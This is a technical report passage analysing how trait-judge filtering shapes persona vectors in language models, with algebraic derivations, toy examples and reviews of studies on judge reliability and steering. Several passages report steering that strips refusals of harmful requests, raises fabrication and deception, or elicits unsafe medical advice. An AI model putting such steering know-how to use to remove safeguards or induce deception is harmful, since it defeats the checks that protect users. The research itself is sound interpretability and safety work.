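Even so, the gratitude vector passed the usual test for a steering vector. On a seven-point scale, the simulated participants' reported gratitude rose from 3.85 without steering to 6.19 at the highest strength, while the real writing task produced 4.85. But the second vector, which steered toward having control, changed a measure it wasn't supposed to affect. It lowered the participants' desire for predictability from 5.29 to 4.73, although the real writing task had no reliable effect on it. Fan considers the results compatible with a direction that tracks topic and wording at least as much as feeling.

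A typical persona vector should be less contaminated than this, because its average leaves out the instruction tokens and both groups answer the same questions. But in the gratitude result, steering raised the intended score step by step, as it would have with a clean vector. A rising trait score is therefore poor evidence that a persona vector is free of contamination from topic and wording.

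## What discarding low-scoring responses does to the vector

The trait filter changes a persona vector only by determining which responses enter an average, so its effect follows from simple algebra for any model or trait. The derivations below are original to this report, and the numbers are invented.

### How far the average moves

Take all the responses sampled under the positive prompts, and let *p* be the retention rate, the share that pass the filter. Write *k* for the average activation of the kept responses, *d* for the average of the dropped ones and *m* for the average of all of them. If every response counts equally, the full average is a weighted mix:

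$$m = p\,k + (1-p)\,d$$

Subtracting this from *k* gives the retention identity:

$$k - m = (1-p)(k-d)$$

The filter moves the average by the share of responses it drops, 1 − *p*, times the gap between the average kept response and the average dropped response. If 950 of 1,000 responses pass, the average moves by 5% of the gap. If 500 pass, it moves by half the gap. This holds at every layer and for any filtering rule. If a recipe also checks coherence, *p* is the share of responses that pass both checks.

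A filter that drops little therefore changes little, unless the few dropped responses are extremely unlike the rest. The identity also limits how far the vector can turn. If the filter shifts the vector by at most a fraction ρ of its original length, the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of at least

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

If the gap between the mean activations of the kept and dropped positive responses is as long as the unfiltered persona vector, dropping 5% of the positive responses leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the filtered and unfiltered vectors. Dropping half leaves a similarity of at least 0.87.

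Suppose the evil prompt adds the same component *c* to the activations of every response written under it, including the refusals. Then *c* is in both *k* and *d* and cancels in the difference between them, so the filtered average contains all of *c*, just as the unfiltered one did. A stricter cut-off would not remove *c*, because every response it could keep also contains *c*.

Other features of the responses do change, and the identity can be rewritten to show which ones. Let *z* be 1 for a kept response and 0 for a dropped one. Then:

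$$k - m = \frac{\text{Cov}(z, h)}{p}$$

The filter shifts the average of every feature that correlates with passing, whether or not the judge was asked about it. If 60% of the kept evil responses and 10% of the dropped ones contain gloating, a filter that keeps half the responses raises the share with gloating from 35% to 60%. A filter that keeps 90% raises it only from 55% to 60%.

All of this assumes that each response has the same weight. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so long responses count for more. The identity still holds, but *p* becomes the share of tokens kept. This matters for refusals, which are often short. If half of the responses are refusals of 20 tokens and the other half are evil answers of 180, the refusals make up only 10% of the tokens, so filtering them out changes the average less than it would if each response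 had the same weight.

### Both sides of the contrast

The usual filter acts on both the positive and the negative group. With plus and minus signs marking the two groups, the filtered vector differs from the purely prompted vector by:

$$v_{\text{filtered}} - v_{\text{prompted}} = (1-p_+)(k_+ - d_+) \;-\; (1-p_-)(k_- - d_-)$$

If the filter works as intended, the dropped positive responses lack the trait, so removing them moves the positive group's mean toward it. In the negative group, the filter removes responses that show the trait despite instructions, which moves that group's mean away from the trait. The vector is the positive mean minus the negative mean, so both shifts lengthen it along the trait. For example, if the means of the kept and dropped responses differ by 10 units along the trait in each group, dropping 20% of the positive responses and 10% of the negative ones adds 2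 + 1 = 3 units.

Filtering leaves in place the components that every response in a group shares. If each evil prompt adds *c*₊ to the activations and each kind prompt adds *c*₋, the filtered and unfiltered vectors both contain the full difference *c*₊ − *c*₋.

*Persona Vectors in Games* filters matched pairs, so both groups have the same retention rate *q*, the share of pairs in which both responses pass. Filtering moves the vector by (1 − *q*) times the gap between the average difference in the kept pairs and the average difference in the dropped ones. The rate *q* can't exceed the lower of the two groups' separate retention rates, and it can be as low as their sum minus 1. With rates of 0.6 and 0.9, between 50% and 60% of pairs are kept. Filtering in pairs can therefore move the vector further than filtering the groups separately, but some dropped pairs contain one response that passes,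 which narrows the gap between kept and dropped pairs.

### When the filter helps and when it hurts

Suppose again that activations have only two numbers, the first for the trait and the second for an instruction artifact. Suppose also that the negative group's average stays fixed at (0, 0), so the vector equals the positive group's average. The vector's cosine with the trait axis then measures how pure it is, with 1 meaning that it contains no artifact.

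| Kept average | Dropped average | Retention rate | Vector without filter | Vector with filter | Cosine with trait axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | (0, 4) | 0.5 | (5, 4) | (10, 4) | Rises from 0.78 to 0.93 |
| (10, 4) | (0, 4) | 0.9 | (9, 4) | (10, 4) | Rises from 0.91 to 0.93 |
| (10, 6) | (5, 0) | 0.5 | (7.5, 3) | (10, 6) | Falls from 0.93 to 0.86 |

A dropped average of (0, 4) is consistent with refusals, in which the model declined to be evil but its activations still contain information about the instruction. When half of the responses are like this, filtering doubles the trait component from 5 to 10 but leaves the artifact component at 4. Adding the raw vector therefore steers the model just as strongly along the artifact as before. If the vector is first rescaled to length 1, filtering reduces its artifact component from 0.62 to 0.37.

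With the same kept and dropped responses but a retention rate of 0.9, filtering improves the vector very little, because the unfiltered vector, (9, 4), is already close to the filtered one.

In the bottom row, the filter makes the vector worse. The dropped responses, at (5, 0), might give mildly harmful advice in an ordinary tone. They show some of the trait and none of the artifact, but they score below 50. The kept responses, at (10, 6), are those in which the model followed the instruction most closely, including its malice. Keeping only these doubles the artifact from 3 to 6 but increases the trait by only a third. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered vectors wouldn't reveal the damage, since their cosine similarity is 0.99.

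A simple rule separates the good cases from the bad. Write *t* for the trait component and *a* for the artifact, with subscripts for kept and dropped responses. As long as the trait components are positive, the filter makes the vector purer exactly when

$$\frac{a_k}{t_k} < \frac{a_d}{t_d}$$

Filtering improves the vector only if the dropped responses have more artifact per unit of trait than the kept ones. For refusals that express no trait, this ratio is infinite, so the filter helps. For the mild advice it is 0, against 0.6 for the kept responses, so the filter hurts. The retention rate determines how much the vector changes, but not whether it improves.

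With real activations, the dropped responses give some indication of which case applies. The filter probably helps if most of them are refusals, but it could easily make the vector worse if most are half-hearted or subdued expressions of the trait, particularly when the trait is defined so that more overt displays score higher.

The judge's task also affects the vector. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), which samples 500 responses per group from Qwen3.5-9B, the judge removes responses that "do not follow their assigned system prompt". This selects for compliance directly, whereas a judge that scores only the trait does so indirectly, because a model under an evil prompt usually shows evil by complying. With direct selection, any difference in activations between close and loose compliance is likely to end up in the vector. The bottom row of the table covers this case, although nothing shows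 that the vectors in *Behavioral Couplings* were actually affected.

### Vectors read before the response

At the last prompt token, all responses to the same prompt and question have identical activations, which leaves the filter little to do. To see how little, split its effect into two parts. Let there be *N* combinations of prompt and question, all sampled equally often, and let *p*ₓ be the retention rate for combination *x*:

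$$k - m = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{p_x}{p}\,(k_x - m_x)}_{\text{choosing among responses}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left(\frac{p_x}{p} - 1\right) m_x}_{\text{reweighting prompts}}$$

Over response tokens, both parts can be large. At the last prompt token, *k*ₓ equals *m*ₓ for every combination with a surviving response, so the part that comes from choosing among responses is zero and only the reweighting remains. The same is true of the average over all prompt tokens, one of the three versions that *Persona Matters* computes.

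Reweighting can create the imbalance between questions that filtering in matched pairs prevents. Suppose there are two questions with ten responses each. Under the evil prompt, nine responses about a lost wallet pass the filter and only one about a child does. The wallet question then makes up 90% of the positive average but, if every negative response passes, only 50% of the negative one. At the last prompt token, the filter has added to the vector

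$$0.4\,(h_{\text{wallet}} - h_{\text{child}})$$

where both activations are those under the evil prompt.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses filtered vectors from this position. Its prompts for the "compliant" trait tell the model either to answer everything in full or to be as evasive as possible. Each side pairs eight instructions with 15 questions, giving 120 combinations. With one response per combination, the roughly 200 samples retained "per condition" can't all come from one side. They would fit if a condition covers both sides, for a total of 240 combinations. In that case, the filter changed the vector only by leaving out about 40 combinations.

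Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nevertheless cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56.2% of the steered responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers and were typically incoherent or off topic. Luikham also got the strongest steering from the last prompt token. On questions that gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, a direction extracted there from instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8, while one extracted from response tokens raised it to 41.0. A vector that contains no information about any response can evidently steer strongly, so strong steering doesn't show that a filter worked.

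Filtering could make sense at this position if the model has effectively settled on its behavior before it starts writing. Prompts with many passing responses may then be the ones that put it in the relevant state, so it would be sensible to give them more weight. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) relies on a similar idea when it uses activations from before any reasoning token as a proxy for a model's "latent propensity" to call a tool. But Luikham's results on spontaneous deception count against this defense. Probes trained to separate deceptive from honest responses reached a balanced accuracy of 0.934 on response tokens, but only 0.530 at the last prompt token, where guessing would give 0.5. It remains an open question whether activations at the last prompt token better predict compliance when a system prompt demands the trait.

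### Comparing responses to the same prompt

To cancel the prompt, a researcher can compare responses that show the trait with responses that don't, both written under the same prompt. For each combination that produced both kinds, subtract the dropped average from the kept one, and then average over the combinations:

$$s = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_x (k_x - d_x)$$

*N*′ is the number of such combinations. Anything a prompt adds equally to all its responses now cancels exactly. The method works only over response tokens, because every difference is zero at the last prompt token.

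This contrast is closely related to the filter. With a single positive prompt and question, and no change to the negative group, the retention identity becomes:

$$v_{\text{filtered}} = v_{\text{prompted}} + (1-p)\,s$$

Filtering thus mixes some of the same-prompt contrast into the purely prompted vector. In the toy case with refusals at (0, 4), the contrast is (10, 0), which lies entirely along the trait axis. In the case with mild advice at (5, 0), it is (5, 6), whose cosine with the trait axis is only 0.64, lower than that of the prompted vector with or without the filter. Comparing responses under the same prompt removes the prompt's shared effect, but whatever separates close compliance from loose compliance then makes up more of the vector.

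The contrast also needs both kinds of response in reasonable numbers. If individual responses vary by the same amount in both groups, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

for *n* responses. With 1,000 responses, a split of 980 to 20 makes the typical error about 3.6 times as large as an even split does. A model that nearly always complies, or nearly always refuses, gives the method very little to work with.

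The responses without the trait may also differ from the others in other ways. Under an evil prompt, many of them will be refusals, so the contrast will include the difference between answering and refusing. Leaving out the refusals and using only harmless answers would help, if enough of those answers remain.

Labeling examples by content doesn't prevent this mixing. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* used a public dataset of requests and responses, with no persona prompts, and built an "unsafe" direction by subtracting the average for safe examples from the average for highly unsafe ones. Part of the resulting vector pushed models toward refusing or calling a request illegal. In three of four combinations of model and layer, steering with the full vector didn't raise the score on a test of harmful compliance. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 13, the full vector raised the score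 from 0.018 to 0.057, and removing the refusal component raised it to 0.352. The safe and unsafe examples came from different requests, so comparing responses to the same request might have avoided part of the problem.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) illustrates the same limitation at the start of generation. It subtracts the average for items on which a model did not derail from the average for items on which it did. The labels reflect the model's behavior, but the two groups contain different items, so any systematic difference in subject or difficulty enters the vector.

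A few published vectors do hold the prompt constant. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) subtracted average activations on safe answers from those on unsafe answers to the same medical questions. One unsafe answer in their training data tells someone quitting methamphetamine that withdrawal is often mild and needs no professional support. Neither set of answers comes with a persona instruction, so the vector can't contain one. Adding the vector to a middle layer of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct produced unsafe advice on medicine and other subjects, which shows that a vector can steer broadly without being extracted from opposing system prompts.

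The vector also has weaknesses, however. Mukherjee and colleagues took the answers from existing datasets and recorded the activations in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to give unsafe advice. Any other differences between the two sets of answers, such as length or confidence, remain in the vector. The vector also reflects how a fine-tuned model processes text it didn't write, which may not match an ordinary model's state as it writes harmful advice.

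Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, also held the system prompt constant. The prompt told Qwen3.5-4B that it was a person called Sam texting a friend, and gave Sam no personality. For each of eight incoming messages, they wrote a guarded reply and an eager one of about the same length. When the message was a request to meet again soon, the guarded reply was "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see", and the eager one proposed tomorrow. The researchers ran both replies to each message through the model and looked for individual neurons that responded differently.

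Increasing the selected neuron's activation made Sam more distant. On a scale from 1 to 5, three judge models gave average distance ratings of 2.58 to 2.96, compared with 1.08 to 1.17 without steering and 1.17 to 2.00 when steering randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. The search was for a single neuron rather than a full persona vector, but it isolated the trait in the same way.

At first they compared guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant. The neurons they found this way had little effect or made the model sound like a help desk. The comparison failed because the replies differed in who seemed to be speaking, even though the prompt was held constant. The search worked only after they rewrote the comparison replies in Sam's own voice.

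Even in the final set, all eight eager replies contain an exclamation mark and none of the guarded ones does, so punctuation alone separates the groups perfectly. Such accidents are hard to avoid with only eight pairs. Filtering with a judge that scored the replies for distance would not have removed this flaw, because all 16 would have passed.

Lu and colleagues already have most of what they would need to contrast a model's own responses to the same prompts. Their "fully" and "somewhat" vectors for a character come from responses to the same five system prompts. Subtracting the "somewhat" vector from the "fully" vector would cancel much of what those prompts contribute, although some prompts or questions may produce full role-play more often than others. But the judge's categories depend heavily on whether the model calls itself an AI, so the difference would probably reflect that more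 than anything specific to the character.

For a trait such as evil, nobody seems to have published a vector computed by subtracting activations on a model's failed responses from those on its successful ones under the same prompt. The standard method already generates and scores the necessary responses, but discards the failures.

### Reading the responses without the prompt

The other way to cancel the system prompt's effect is to generate responses with the prompt but leave it out when recording activations. The researcher filters the responses as usual, then runs each kept response through the model with only the user's question before it, so the response tokens can't attend to the prompt. In the toy case with a kept average of (10, 4), the result would be (10, 0) if the artifact consists entirely of information that attention brings in from the prompt.

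Removing the prompt doesn't remove an artifact that is in the wording of the response. If the model gloats because it was prompted to be malicious, the gloating is still in the text when the model reads it without the prompt, and the average stays at (10, 4). The method separates the instruction's direct influence during writing from the influence of the text already written, but it doesn't separate the trait from the style in which the model expressed it.

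Removing the system prompt when computing activations can also remove part of the trait. While a model writes under an evil prompt, some of its activations may represent a harmful aim that isn't yet apparent in the text. Without the prompt, the opening words may look harmless, and the model has no basis for representing that aim until it becomes apparent in the text. This would particularly weaken vectors for traits that depend on motive. If steering is weaker after the prompt is removed, the cause could therefore be the loss of either the artifact or the trait.

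Another concern is that the model is now reading text it would never have written in that context. An ordinary assistant's activations may reflect surprise at a cruel answer but not at a kind one, and the vector could pick up that difference. Some evidence suggests that a model's own inclinations matter less than one might expect. When Lu and colleagues passed responses from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B through the base version, the vectors for each character had cosine similarities above 0.99 between the two models. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because each vector is a plain average that includes a large component common to all characters. The comparison also changed the model rather than removing a prompt.

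Removing the system prompt also changes the format of the conversation, but this effect should mostly cancel if the researcher removes the prompt from both groups. The researcher could instead run both groups through the model under the same neutral system prompt, much as Chawla and Dhiman did with their handwritten replies.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) may be a published example of recording activations without the system prompt. A model answers each user prompt under an aligned system prompt and a malicious one, and a classifier learns to separate the average activations of the two responses. The formula for those activations includes only the user's prompt and the response, though this may be shorthand. Heyman and Vandeputte certainly ran responses without the steering prompt, but they did so to isolate the prompt's contribution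 and steer with it, rather than discard it.

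## How reliable the judge is, and what the filter throws away

The judge makes mistakes in both directions, although this report has so far treated its scores as correct. Geng and colleagues give the most detailed count of these mistakes. Their filter keeps responses that score above 70 for one trait and below 30 for its opposite. For each trait, they generated 150 candidate responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, three for each combination of ten scenarios and five fictional characters known for the trait. They started with 414 trait pairs and kept 385, after dropping 12 that lacked ten valid scenarios and 17 in which one trait had fewer than ten passing responses.

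### Checking the judge against people

To test the filter, Geng and colleagues drew 100 responses from ten randomly chosen trait pairs. Four people labeled each response as showing one trait, its opposite, or "hard to tell", without seeing which trait the prompt had asked for or how the judge had scored it. The sample roughly matched the judge's mix of kept, middling and reversed responses, so it included many borderline cases.

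Two annotators chose the same label 76% of the time on average, and the judge agreed with them 73% of the time, so the judge is about as good as another annotator. But annotators disagree on about a quarter of these responses, which limits how much a better judge could help.

Of the responses the filter kept, 79% showed the prompted trait according to the most common human label, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite trait. The filter kept 82% of the responses in which people saw the prompted trait and 37% of those in which they didn't. These rates imply that people saw the prompted trait in about 63 of the 100 responses, and that the filter kept about 52 of those and 14 of the other 37. About a third of the responses it threw away were therefore usable, since people saw the prompted trait in them.

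The sample has only about 66 kept responses, so the true share of good ones could easily be anywhere from 69% to 89%. The 37% is probably too low, because Geng and colleagues made sure to include at least one reversed response from every trait pair, and the filter never keeps those.

How much these mistakes matter depends on whether they have anything in common. Suppose a response that shows the trait contributes 1 along the trait direction, an ambiguous one 0 and an opposite one −1. The kept group then averages 0.79 − 0.06 = 0.73. If the mistakes are otherwise random, they shorten the vector by about a quarter without changing its direction. This is nearly harmless because researchers adjust the steering strength anyway. But if the judge tends to pass any answer with exclamation marks as joyful, the vector will partly represent exclamation marks. We can't tell these cases apart from the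 agreement rate alone, and the likely mistakes differ by trait.

Other comparisons with people give higher or lower figures, partly because they measure different things. *PERSONA* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.91 between GPT-4.1-mini and three human experts, who rated 200 responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well. These correlations are high, but correlation ignores constant offsets. If a judge scored every response 20 points higher than people would, the correlation would stay the same, but many more responses would pass a cut-off of 50.

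*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Two people and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 120 responses with the same rubric. The people agreed with each other 94.8% of the time but with the judge only 78.55% of the time on average, so the judge was clearly worse than a second person in this test. The responses came from models steered at different layers and strengths, so they may have been more unusual than ordinary prompted responses.

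Moskvoretskii and colleagues found 91% agreement, but only on pairs in which the judge had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70. Almost any competent judge should do well on those pairs. The hard cases for the filter are responses scored near 50, which this check left out.

### Swapping the judge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also repeated the extraction with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and left everything else unchanged. For all four traits they studied, the new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the vector extracted using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

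For evil, the share of generated pairs that passed the filter varied with the kind of text the model had to continue. It was 72% for character descriptions, 28% for short stories and 14% for dialogues. The cosine similarities between the two judges' vectors were 0.994, 0.983 and 0.928, respectively. We would expect this from the retention identity, since the judge's decisions have more influence on the average when few responses pass. But three data points don't establish a trend, and the kinds of text differ in other ways.

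High similarity between the vectors obtained with two judges also doesn't show that either judge is accurate. Both may give higher scores to the same theatrical style of evil. Or the filter may change the vector so little that any judge would produce nearly the same one, in which case swapping judges tests very little.

Zeng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge with gpt-oss-20b, which they could run locally. To check it, they had both models score responses that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written under steering. For evil, hallucination and sycophancy, the two judges' average scores changed in similar ways as the steering grew stronger. The judges could still disagree about individual responses, which the filter keeps or discards one at a time. In the main experiments, gpt-oss-20b also scored its own output, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out a shared bias would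 require an independent judge.

### What the Mantel statistic measures

Geng and colleagues compared the model's traits with human ratings from an online quiz in which volunteers scored fictional characters. They counted two traits as closely related in the ratings if the same characters tended to score high on both, and in the model if the traits' vectors pointed in similar directions.

This gives two tables with a number for every pair of traits. The Mantel *r* is the ordinary correlation between the matching entries:

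$$r_{\text{Mantel}} = \text{corr}\left(\{H_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{M_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

*H*ᵢⱼ is the human correlation between traits *i* and *j*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between their vectors. For example, if there were only three traits, the correlations from people's ratings might be 0.8 for warm and forgiving, −0.1 for warm and stubborn, and −0.4 for forgiving and stubborn, while those between the model's vectors might be 0.5, 0 and −0.2. The Mantel *r* would be above 0.99 because the two sets of correlations rise and fall together, even though the model's are closer to zero.

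Each trait appears in many entries of the model's table, so the entries aren't independent and the usual significance test doesn't apply. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the table's trait labels 10,000 times. The Mantel *r* for all 385 traits was 0.765 with the original labels, and no shuffled table came close. It was still 0.708 after they removed comparisons between near-synonyms, which any language model should get right.

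A high Mantel *r* is good evidence that the vectors are related to the traits, but it does little to show whether they reflect the model's behavior or its instructions. The prompts name the traits, and the words "warm" and "forgiving" are already related in meaning, so vectors that recorded only the prompts' wording might reproduce much of the human pattern.

A further test by Geng and colleagues partly addresses this. They ran quotations from 256 fictional characters, none of whom appeared in the extraction prompts, through the model and measured how closely the activations aligned with each trait vector. Across all 385 traits, the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of the characters, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. The quotations came with no instruction to show a trait, so the vectors must contain some information that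 carries over to ordinary text. But the vectors seem to respond to how a character talks. Little John's blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion.

### How much the cut-off matters

Geng and colleagues tested their cut-offs of 30 and 70 by recomputing the vectors from smaller sets of responses, selected either with stricter cut-offs or by taking fixed numbers of the highest-scoring responses for each trait. They compared the results for the 112 traits that had enough responses under every rule.

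| Responses used | Mantel *r* with human ratings | Correlation with the 30/70 model table |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 or above 70 | 0.864 | 1.000 |
| Below 20 or above 80 | 0.865 | 0.998 |
| Below 10 or above 90 | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| 30 most extreme per trait | 0.854 | 0.980 |
| 20 most extreme per trait | 0.845 | 0.972 |
| 10 most extreme per trait | 0.832 | 0.958 |

Stricter selection did not improve the match with human ratings, which was practically unchanged with cutoffs of 20 and 80 and slightly worse under every stricter rule. The decline is probably because averages over fewer responses are noisier. The most extreme responses may also be less representative of the trait, and this design can't separate the two explanations.

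All six rows of the table are selections from an already filtered pool, because Geng and colleagues had saved activations only for responses that passed the original cut-offs. As they acknowledge, the table therefore doesn't compare filtering with no filtering. Including the rejected responses could change the vectors a great deal or hardly at all.

The result also applies mainly to traits that the model expresses readily. A trait pair was included in the comparison only if the model produced enough responses scoring below 10 and above 90, so it followed those prompts unusually well. The 112 included traits have a Mantel *r* of 0.864 under the original cut-offs, compared with 0.765 for the full set. The choice of cut-off should matter most for traits that the model does not express strongly or readily, and most of those are missing.

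Geng and colleagues did include the rejected responses in one calculation. For each trait pair, they measured the gap between the judge's average scores for the two traits before filtering. Pairs with a wider gap tended to match the human pattern better, with a correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between traits. This is consistent with weak compliance or noisy scoring spoiling some vectors even after filtering, but the model may also represent certain traits less well, which would reduce both the gap and the match with the human pattern.

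### What character names add

A researcher whose filter rejects too many responses can change the prompts instead of the cut-off. The table gives the full results for Geng and colleagues' three kinds of prompts. The last column covers the 220 traits for which all three methods gave a usable vector.

| What the prompt names | Trait pairs with enough responses, of 402 | Harmful traits with too few, of 54 | Mantel *r* on 220 shared traits |
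|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | 255 (63%) | 18 | 0.635 |
| Character only | 310 (77%) | 5 | 0.707 |
| Character and trait | 385 (96%) | 0 | 0.775 |

Geng and colleagues attribute the missing harmful traits to safety training, which makes the model decline to act them out. That seems right but explains only a small part of the loss. Of the 147 trait pairs that failed with trait-only prompts, at most 18 were morally loaded pairs that fell short on the harmful side. The other 129 or more must have failed for other reasons, so a low retention rate is not always a sign of refusal. Most likely the model gave mild answers that scored between 30 and 70.

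The rise in Mantel *r* from 0.635 to 0.775 suggests that character names also improve the vectors, but part of the rise may occur only because the prompts and the benchmark share a source.

Geng and colleagues chose the characters whom quiz volunteers had rated highest or lowest on each trait, and the same ratings make up the human table. People who rate a character as cunning may also rate him as ambitious and cold. A prompt that names him then elicits those traits too, in the combinations that score well on the benchmark. Even prompts that named a character but no trait reached 0.707.

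The choice of character also affects the vector itself. Vectors for the same trait built from different pairs of characters had a median similarity of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for vectors of different traits. So the vectors are specific to their traits, but a good part of each one depends on which characters the model played.

### When a group comes back empty

Sometimes no response survives the filter, as when gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil assistant. Yet when Zeng and colleagues took the direction from a fine-tuned variant, it raised evil scores in the original model. A model can evidently have a usable direction for a trait even when the standard recipe can't extract that direction.

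Even the variant didn't comply consistently. Its responses to the evil prompts had an average trait score of 55.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 41, so more than a quarter of them must have scored below 50.

Helpful traits probably cause the same problem in the negative group. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the model already scores at least 70 on it without steering and steering adds little. Of the 53 traits they tested, 24 were natural in Qwen3-8B and 29 in gpt-oss-20b, including "ethical" and "collaborative". For such traits, the negative prompt is the one that asks for unusual behavior, so the negative group is more likely to have too few responses left after filtering.

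### Few responses, and unusual ones

Researchers usually set a minimum number of passing responses, which can be very low. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses for each character and kept a character if at least ten of them, less than 1%, fell into one of their role-play categories. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) selects pairs of positive and negative responses whose scores differ by at least 50 points, and requires ten such pairs per trait. Its settings yield 400 positive and 400 negative responses.

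Small groups make noisy averages. If individual responses vary by σ² in both groups, the expected squared error of the vector is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

for *n*₊ positive and *n*₋ negative responses. With 10 positive and 1,000 negative responses, the bracket is 0.101. Unlimited negative responses would lower it only to 0.100. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a one-sided version of this result: with the examples of a concept held fixed, the variance falls in proportion to 1/*N* as the number *N* of random comparison examples grows. Extra examples on one side do nothing for uncertainty on the other.

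How many responses are enough depends on the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from random subsets with a vector from 500 pairs of examples. On most datasets the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. If the error is purely random, the similarity to the true direction follows roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c/n}}$$

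where *c* measures how noisy the data are. A dataset that only just reaches 0.9 at 100 pairs has a *c* of about 23, which implies a similarity of only 0.55 at ten pairs. Geng and colleagues' results look much better than that, since ten responses per trait nearly reproduced their full table. But those were the ten clearest responses for traits the model expresses easily, and a comparison across thousands of trait pairs can hide errors in individual vectors.

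Strict filtering has a drawback even when the judge is perfect, because it leaves fewer examples. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering improved as the number of contrasting examples grew, even though the average difference between positive and negative activations shrank. It recommends collecting more examples rather than looking for the most distinct ones. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the strictness of a filter, so it supports loose cut-offs only indirectly.

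Sampling more responses doesn't remove the filter's selection bias. Suppose a model refuses nearly all evil prompts, and only 20 of 1,000 responses pass. Fifteen of those answer a question about office gossip, where the harm is mild enough that the model complies. The resulting vector mostly represents spiteful gossip. Generating 100,000 responses would yield about 2,000 that pass and cut the random error to a tenth, but three quarters of the passing responses would still be about gossip.

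When so few responses pass, they determine almost all of the positive side of the vector. They may come from the mildest questions, from a prompt that reads like fiction, or from the rare times the model spoke like a villain. Such responses may not resemble how the model would cause harm unprompted.

The bias is worst for the traits safety researchers most want to measure, because developers train models to resist them. The overall retention rate gives some warning of this bias, but a breakdown by question and by system prompt would be more useful, since 200 passing responses spread evenly over 20 questions are much better evidence about a trait than 200 responses to the same two questions.

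## Filtered vectors compared with purely prompted ones

No published study appears to compare the same persona vector with and without the trait filter. The test would take little extra work because anyone who follows the recipe already has the rejected responses, so someone may have an unreported result. A few papers make related comparisons. Geng and colleagues varied their cut-offs, but only among responses that had already passed the filter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the judge but kept the filter. They call the filter "crucial" for models early in training, which often write garbled text, but they report no vector computed without it.

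### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test starts with one pool of responses, sampled from one model with one set of prompts and questions. The researcher computes one vector from the whole pool and another from the responses that pass the filter, using the same layer and averaging over the same tokens. Token position is easy to overlook. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* filters responses but records activations before the response begins. Those activations don't depend on the response, so filtering can change the vector very little. Finding no effect there would be weak evidence about vectors averaged over response tokens.

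The coherence check should apply to both the filtered and the purely prompted vectors. Most recipes drop incoherent responses in the same step as responses that lack the trait, so skipping that step would measure the combined effect of both filters.

Filtering also leaves fewer responses, which makes the vector noisier. If 300 of 1,000 responses pass, the researcher also needs vectors from several random samples of 300 responses. These show how much the vector changes by chance, and only a larger change counts as an effect of the filter.

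The mix of questions also needs a control, because a skewed mix can weaken steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) built vectors for ten concepts, first from balanced examples and then from equally large sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. With one method based on averages, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing that direction brought the score back to 0.583. Persona vectors should be less affected, since both sets of responses answer the same questions, but a filter that rejects responses to some questions mostly from one set creates the same kind of imbalance. Building an unfiltered vector with the filtered vector's mix of questions would show how much of the filter's effect comes from this imbalance.

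The two vectors then need comparing in three ways, and cosine similarity is the simplest. It measures how much the filter changed the vector's direction, but it doesn't measure changes in length. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that deliberately mislabeling some of the examples used to compute steering vectors for three models made steering noticeably worse, although the angle of the vectors barely changed.

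Failed responses can have the same effect. Suppose that responses which ignore the evil prompt have the same average activation, *n*, as responses to the kind prompt. With a retention rate of *p* and a kept average of *k*, the purely prompted vector is:

$$p\,k + (1-p)\,n - n = p\,(k-n)$$

This is the filtered vector multiplied by *p*. If half of the responses fail, the purely prompted vector points in the same direction but is half as long. Steering with the same multiple of each vector would make the filter look very useful, although doubling the multiple of the purely prompted vector would have the same effect.

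Steering tests should therefore compare the vectors at equal coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte describe a binary search for the steering strength that gives a target coherence. They start with the range from 0 to 10 and measure average coherence at the midpoint. If it is above the target, they continue in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half, until the range is narrower than 0.01 or they reach a set number of steps. They then estimate the trait score at the target coherence from the two closest results, one on each side.

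The last comparison measures how well each vector detects responses that show the trait without being prompted to. An instruction artifact can help a vector steer, but it should be of little use for recognizing behavior that no instruction produced. Detection is therefore the most informative of the three measures for judging whether the filter removed artifacts, though it requires examples of spontaneous behavior.

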